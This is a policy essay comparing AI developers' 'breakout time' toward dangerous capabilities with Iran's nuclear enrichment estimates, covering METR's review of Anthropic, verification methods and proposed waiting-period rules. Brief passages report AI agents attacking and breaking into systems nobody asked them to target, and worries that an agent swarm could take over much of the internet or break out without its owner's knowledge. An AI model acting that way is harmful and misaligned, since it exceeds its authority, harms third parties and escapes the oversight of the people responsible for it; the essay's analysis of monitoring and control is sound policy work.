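In the last row of the table, a developer that starts at twice the old pace finishes in six and a half months if its AI researchers improve continuously. If it gets a better model only every six months, it takes nine months. It makes 12 months' worth of progress in the first six, then moves at four times the old pace and finishes in another three. Anthropic finished three models between July and October 2026, so its cycle may be closer to one or two months.

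METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data at Anthropic over the next 12 months, according to Infobae. But it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and had little confidence in the conclusion. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

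### How the spread compares with Iran's

The estimates run from 4 to 54 months if the remaining progress is 24 months, and from 4 months to more than 30 years if it could be either 24 or 48 months. Even with METR's central figure of 2 and 24 months of remaining progress, they run from about 10 months to nearly 3 years, depending on which view of the feedback is right.

Estimates for Iran were much closer together while inspectors had access. Heinonen's and the Wisconsin Project's estimates from the 3.5% stock in 2015 differed by a factor of about two. The 2014 Iranian study's estimate was much further from John Kerry's, but other analysts could identify and correct the inputs that caused the gap, whereas the AI estimate has no such obvious error.

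The range for an AI developer is more like Iran's since June 2025, when the loss of inspections left possible breakout times from five days to almost six years. Inspectors could narrow Iran's range within weeks if they were allowed to count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium. Better access would also narrow the AI range, but by less, because any estimate of the feedback's strength is a prediction about research nobody has done yet.

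### What only the developer can see

Cunningham and colleagues publish a list of the data they would like AI companies to release. Combined with what METR examined at Anthropic, it shows how much of the calculation takes place out of public view:

| Input | What outsiders have | What the developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress already made | Scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models |
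| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 3 to 10 times a year, with little good data since 2024 | The compute that each training run used |
| Research spending on people, experiments and agents | Partial estimates, and no data on agents | Its own accounts |
| Effect of a better model on research | Staff surveys and a few published tests | Records of which advances AI made, and the means to run experiments |
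| Chips it could move to research | Estimates of its total compute | Its allocation, contracts and plans |

Some of this would be cheap to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would indicate whether researchers or compute limits progress more. A better test would be to give teams random amounts of each, but that would be expensive and take a lot of research time.

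Access to a developer's data does not guarantee that the public learns the answer. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, among other evidence, from METR's report, as thezvi notes. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace. According to Infobae, staff at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to interpret even the full data. A developer could therefore calculate its own breakout time more accurately than anyone else and still be wrong by months.

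## Where does the comparison with enrichment fail, and what rules could still rest on it?

The comparison with enrichment is weakest on warning signs. A state must change how it runs its centrifuges before they can make bomb material, and inspectors can see the change. An AI developer already uses its research capacity to build stronger models, so it needs no such change. The other differences mostly make an AI estimate less precise. Rules can still rest on a poor estimate if a false alarm does little harm, which is true of an outside review but not of a legal minimum number of months.

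### Units and finish lines

A separative work unit means the same thing at Natanz as at a plant in the Netherlands, but research progress has no such unit. The size of a "month of progress at the old pace" depends on the company, the base period and the tests. METR warned that the acceleration it found at Anthropic might not extend from tasks that a computer can grade to "messy" ones, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026).

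Defenders of the comparison can reply that outsiders also had to estimate what Iran's centrifuges produced, and still got useful answers because they applied one formula consistently. The best candidate for a similar unit is effective compute. In a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Fist and colleagues want companies to measure progress in effective compute and show how much of it comes from larger training runs, better algorithms, better data and other sources. That would make it possible to compare one company's progress from year to year. But the SWU formula also gives the amount of enrichment work needed for a bomb, and nobody has a formula for how much effective compute a particular danger requires.

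The endpoint for a bomb is partly a convention too. Assuming 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27.8 kg cuts the enrichment work by about a quarter. For AI, the candidate endpoints are entirely different from one another. IFP lists, purely as illustrations, a system that can break widely used encryption, one that can design a biological weapon cheap enough to make with ordinary equipment, and a loss-of-control incident above some level of harm. These might occur years apart.

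A regulator could pick several thresholds and estimate a time for each. IFP adds that concrete thresholds might help people compromise when they disagree about how fast automation will go. Someone who thinks a capability is decades away gives up little by agreeing to rules that apply when it arrives. This works less well when a company expects to reach the capability next year.

A bomb needs the same amount of uranium however well its target has prepared, but a hacking ability becomes much less dangerous once defenders have fixed their software. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, which it says leaves the United States about four months to prepare. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down to allow "enough time for society to harden", according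 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The level of AI capability that counts as dangerous can therefore rise during the warning period, if defenders use the time.

### What inspectors can count

Removing uranium from a plant leaves the plant with less of it, but copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leaves the original in place. IFP believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. A rival can also use distillation, training its own model on another model's answers. IFP cites an industry estimate that countering Chinese distillation would add about seven months to the American lead, which is now about eight months.

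The strongest reply is that a copied model still needs chips, which nobody can copy. IFP describes several ways to check how chips are being used. Meters could record a data centre's power use, which differs between training a model and serving customers. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of the work to see whether the results match. A trusted AI system could examine secret files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory.

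None of these methods is ready, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. An operator might also disguise training as ordinary use. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so an inspector who watched only the chips would have missed it, even with a perfect count.

IFP views nuclear precedents favourably, citing US-Soviet cooperation on non-proliferation and Project Vela, the American programme for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. But instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while a training run looks from outside like a building using a lot of electricity.

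Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue against the comparison in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Their earlier work on nuclear leverage found a "sweet spot" for latent states, but they place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has visible plants in a narrow industry, while civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets.

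Enrichment also has both civilian and military uses, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. But the two products differ in the grade of the uranium, which an instrument can measure, and AI research has no equivalent measure. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies create one by forming a "cartel" that enforces watermarks, distinct hardware or other standards to make military AI recognisable. This would not help much if the worry is a company's ordinary commercial research.

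Estimates for AI also go out of date faster. Iran's enrichment capacity rose when it installed more or better machines, which inspectors could count. IFP says the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year. Anthropic proposed in June that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities instead of compute, according to The Decoder. At the rate IFP gives, a compute limit could become ten times too loose between annual reviews.

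### Nothing has to be diverted

To break out from its declared plants, Iran would have had to stop making reactor fuel, rearrange its cascades and feed in uranium that was already enriched. Governments could have started responding at that point. An AI developer would not need to make a comparable switch. IFP reports that leading companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. If so, a company that stopped serving customers would less than double its computing power for development. Its breakout time would therefore be close to the time it was already expected to take to reach the capability.

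However, a law could define a violation even where there is no natural threshold. Nothing special happens to uranium at 3.67% enrichment, but negotiators chose that limit so that crossing it would count as a violation. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar kind of line for AI research, under which a company could not use a much stronger model to improve the next one for a set period after finishing it. An evaluator with access to the company's records might be able to tell if it broke this rule.

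The decision to build a nuclear weapon belongs to a government, while the equivalent decision in AI belongs first to a company, which is usually easier for a government to control than another government is. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By comparison, governments took years to decide what to do about Iran. AI rules should therefore be easier to enforce, at least on companies inside the country that makes them.

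Some people think AI systems may also make the decision to break out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) pointed to the OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over much of the internet. Breakout time leaves out intent, so it can still measure such a system's capacity. But threats aimed at a government or company wouldn't deter a system acting without its owner's knowledge. The warning would have to come from people and software watching the agents inside the company.

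### What a poor estimate could still do

An estimate that runs from four months to decades is too wide to predict when a danger will arrive. Whether it is good enough for a rule depends on what happens under that rule when the estimate is wrong. The three possible rules in the table are illustrations, not existing proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that evaluates advanced AI models.

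| Purpose | Who would measure | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimum margin | Outside evaluators working inside the company, with CAISI checking | Continuing the restricted research after the estimate falls below the margin |
| Trigger safeguards or an outside review | The company, with evaluators checking its inputs | Failing to report the result, or to admit reviewers, by a deadline |
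| Decide which developers to examine first | CAISI, using one method for all | Refusing to supply the data |

The minimum margin would be the hardest rule to enforce. If the law required six months, a leading developer might already be in breach on the shortest defensible estimate, but would have a year or more on the central assumptions. With billions of dollars at stake, the company would contest every assumption, and no inspector could settle the dispute with a measurement.

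The Iran deal avoided this problem because its annex limited the number of centrifuges and the kilograms of enriched uranium, not breakout time itself. Negotiators used breakout time to choose the limits, and inspectors checked that Iran kept to them. Regulators could likewise use a rough estimate for AI to decide how much compute a company may give to automated research, or how much of that work a person must review, and then enforce those rules. They would have to revise the rules often as methods improved.

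A trigger can work with a much worse estimate. For example, once the shortest defensible estimate fell below 12 months, the company might have to tell CAISI within 72 hours and admit outside reviewers within 30 days. The 72-hour deadline matches the one for reporting serious incidents in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It makes sense to set the trigger early because a missed alarm could do far more harm than a false one, which would take up some staff time and cause some inconvenience.

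A trigger that forced a company to pause would need better evidence. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer stop some of its research whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers be notified. A failed test shows what an existing model can do, so it is a stronger reason to stop work than a forecast, though it may come later.

An estimate can also help a regulator decide whom to examine first, because some of the biggest uncertainties affect every developer alike. If one company is closer to a capability and moving faster than another, it ranks first regardless of how strongly AI research speeds itself up. The order is less certain when one company is closer and the other is faster. The table shows such a case, using the same assumptions as the estimate for a single developer. Company A has 24 months of progress left and moves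 at 1.3 times the old pace, and company B has 36 months left and moves at three times the old pace.

| Strength of feedback | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no change in pace) | 18 months | 12 months |
| 55% | 31 months | 28 months |
| 15% | 54 months | 66 months |

With weak feedback, the order reverses. A regulator in this position should probably examine both companies first, and could safely leave a third company until later if it was further away and slower than either. This is a modest use for the number, but it could help CAISI, which has a small staff. IFP wants Congress to fund a staff of at least 184.

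### Do the proposals of 2026 use a time margin?

None of the main proposals would require a developer to stay a certain number of months away from a named danger. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, argues that society may need "the option to buy time" but doesn't give an amount of time or a way of measuring it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories want to prepare for future coordination and are not asking anyone to slow down now.

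IFP proposes a clearer procedure. CAISI would first draw up guidelines on which kinds of automated research are too risky. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to safety work, to defences, or to putting existing AI to use. IFP says a threshold could be a rate of improvement, which is similar to the speed-up in a breakout calculation. But it doesn't choose a rate, and it raises the question of how long policymakers have but doesn't answer it.

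The time margin IFP relies on is the American lead over China. It thinks tighter chip controls, protection of model weights and action against distillation might extend that lead from eight months to over two years, giving American companies time to be careful. The lead is easier to measure than a breakout time because outsiders can compare released models, but it doesn't show how close a company is to building a dangerous system. A company could be two years ahead of every Chinese developer and a month away from a system it couldn't control.

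IFP's recommendations would also leave a regulator short of data for estimating breakout time. IFP would require companies to disclose how they manage risks and report incidents. It also wants them to publish how much research they delegate to AI and how they divide their compute, but it doesn't recommend requiring this by law, so the estimate would depend on what companies chose to share.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from June 2026, comes closer to the idea of breakout time because a shorter path would be worth reporting in itself. According to IFP, the bill would cover an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research, including in ways that "significantly compress timelines". The wording IFP quotes doesn't define "significantly" in months.

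Amodei's plan has more to do with measurement. In September he committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and wrote that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI made the same commitment. Six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

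Embedded evaluators have no time margin to enforce, but they are best placed to calculate one because they could see unreleased models, compute budgets and the share of work that agents do unsupervised. How well they can do this depends on the access they get in practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

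The proposal with the most specific waiting period came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that includes a "speed limit" on AI systems improving their successors. A company that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

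This rule requires a delay, whereas breakout time estimates one. A regulator would need to know only when the company finished the model and how it used the model afterwards, not how far away the danger was. A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations a year in which each model helped to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The rule wouldn't limit how much better each generation could be. Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. Its generations may already be a month or two apart, so that wait would probably not slow it much.

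A waiting period can also create something like a margin. If evaluators judged that a danger was two generations away, two 60-day waits would give people at least 120 days to prepare. But this assumes that developers need each generation to build the next. A company could keep working on the next model with older AI systems and human researchers while it waited.

The difficult part would be deciding what counts as a breach. In Anthropic's trial, staff can still use a new model for safety and security research once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work, but it also makes the model more useful for research. IFP discusses a similar rule that would allow one kind of training only to make models safer, and says that compliance may be impossible to verify in principle.

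Critics of Amodei's plan think it is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). For people who think such a system should never exist, the time a company would need to build one matters mainly for enforcement. Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build such a system first.

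### How the number could do harm

A company whose legal duties depended on its breakout time would have reasons to make that time look long. It could delay testing its best unreleased model, classify research agents as customer service, or describe capability research as safety work. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game. He also says that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping its own, and he takes this as a sign that it would write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary.

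Companies can also gain from seeming close to automating their own research, since investors may pay more for them. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. A regulator therefore can't assume that a company's errors all overstate or all understate how close it is. Anthropic's June proposal would partly remedy this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that a company can't choose the most lenient one.

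Measuring recursive self-improvement is also harder than assigning the job, which OpenAI has proposed giving to CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that OpenAI's framework "reads as a list of obligations" but is a sequence with unstated prerequisites. If Congress required a breakout figure before there was an agreed method, CAISI would have to publish a figure anyway, and people would quote it as if it rested on one.

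Reports already leave out the uncertainty. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace came with a wide interval, and thezvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. The two forecasts describe somewhat different things, but a politician could cite either to support a policy. Publishing a range with its assumptions would help, though readers of the Iran estimates often ignored both.

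A short estimate could also frighten a rival. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. The estimates for Iran became part of the case for war in this way. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees a greater danger in a long period in which nobody knows how far others have progressed. She thinks a faster, more transparent race might be more stable.

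If Kreps is right, publishing estimates could help, but only if they reduced the uncertainty. An estimate of four months to several decades would do little to reduce it, and anyone who wanted to race could quote the low figure. Both governments already distrust efforts to slow down. According to Alberto, Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

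An open attack on another country's data centres is less likely than the bombing of Iran was, at least between the United States and China. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that advanced AI won't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Sabotage and cyberattacks are more plausible, and Mueller warns that it may be hard to prove who was responsible. For that reason, governments might do better to share estimates privately, for instance through the AI dialogue that the two countries agreed to in September 2026. The public would then be less able to check the estimates, and would have to trust two governments as well as the companies.
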